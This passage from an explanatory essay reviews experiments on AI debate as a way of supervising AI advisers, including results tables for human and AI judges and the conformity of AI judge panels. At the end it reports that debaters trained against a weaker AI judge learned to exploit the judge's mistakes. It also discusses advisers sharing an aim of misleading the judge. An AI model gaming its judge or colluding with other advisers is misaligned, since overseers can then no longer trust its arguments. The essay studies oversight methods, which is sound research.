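These advisers compete to be picked but want the judge to believe the same thing, whereas the advisers in Milgrom and Roberts's favourable case want the judge to believe different things. Adding more systems with the same leanings increases the competition to be picked, which is less useful than that kind of disagreement. Sornwanee's model is too simple to predict what real systems would do, but it shows that a larger panel isn't automatically safer.

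### Debate with real judges

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time.

Early results conflicted. In 2022, one- and two-turn debates about long stories didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate helped on the same kind of questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports three explanations for the difference: the 2023 debates lasted until the judge chose to stop, the judge could ask questions, and the judge couldn't read the story at all. In other experiments from 2024, where the debaters had no private information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

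*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed with a single adviser more often as the adviser became stronger, so their accuracy fell. When two advisers debated, judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. This is probably the best experimental reason to prefer two oracles to one, although the strongest systems in the experiment were far weaker than today's.

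Two later studies measured people's accuracy before and after hearing the advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers also tried AI judges.

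| Judges and task | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, COVID-19 claims | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, unfamiliar science | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, unfamiliar science | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, unfamiliar science | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unfamiliar science | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
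| Claude Sonnet 4, unfamiliar science | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |

In the COVID-19 study, people with mainstream views gained the most from having two advisers. A debate raised their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. These people were often right at the start, and a single adviser arguing for the wrong answer could talk them out of the correct one.

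The 16-point gain in the science experiment is less impressive than it looks. The people who heard debates happened to start below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so becoming less attached to their first answers would have been enough to raise their accuracy. The percentages imply 92 judges, and with that many, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. The gain is still in the same direction as the larger differences in the COVID-19 study.

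Combining several people's verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues took a vote that gave more weight to more confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Across the debate and discussion groups, 75.0% of verdicts from people who were at least 85% confident were correct, compared with 61.3% of all verdicts. A town could therefore choose to act only on debates that left its judges this confident, but just 28% or so of verdicts met that standard.

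The results for AI judges matter because human time is expensive, and developers would want to automate most of the judging. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, though the drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Hearing both sides may therefore make a weak AI judge less accurate.

Panels of AI judges had a problem similar to that of identical advisers. Carro and colleagues gave some judges true background beliefs and others false ones, then had them discuss each case after the debate. In panels of seven copies of the same model, outnumbered judges with true beliefs gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges with false beliefs adopted the correct answer 8.6% of the time. When the seven judges came from a mixture of models, outnumbered judges gave up a correct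 answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time.

In most of these experiments the debaters hadn't trained against the judge they were trying to convince. Carro and colleagues describe recent work in which other researchers did train debaters, on mathematical problems with a weaker AI as judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.
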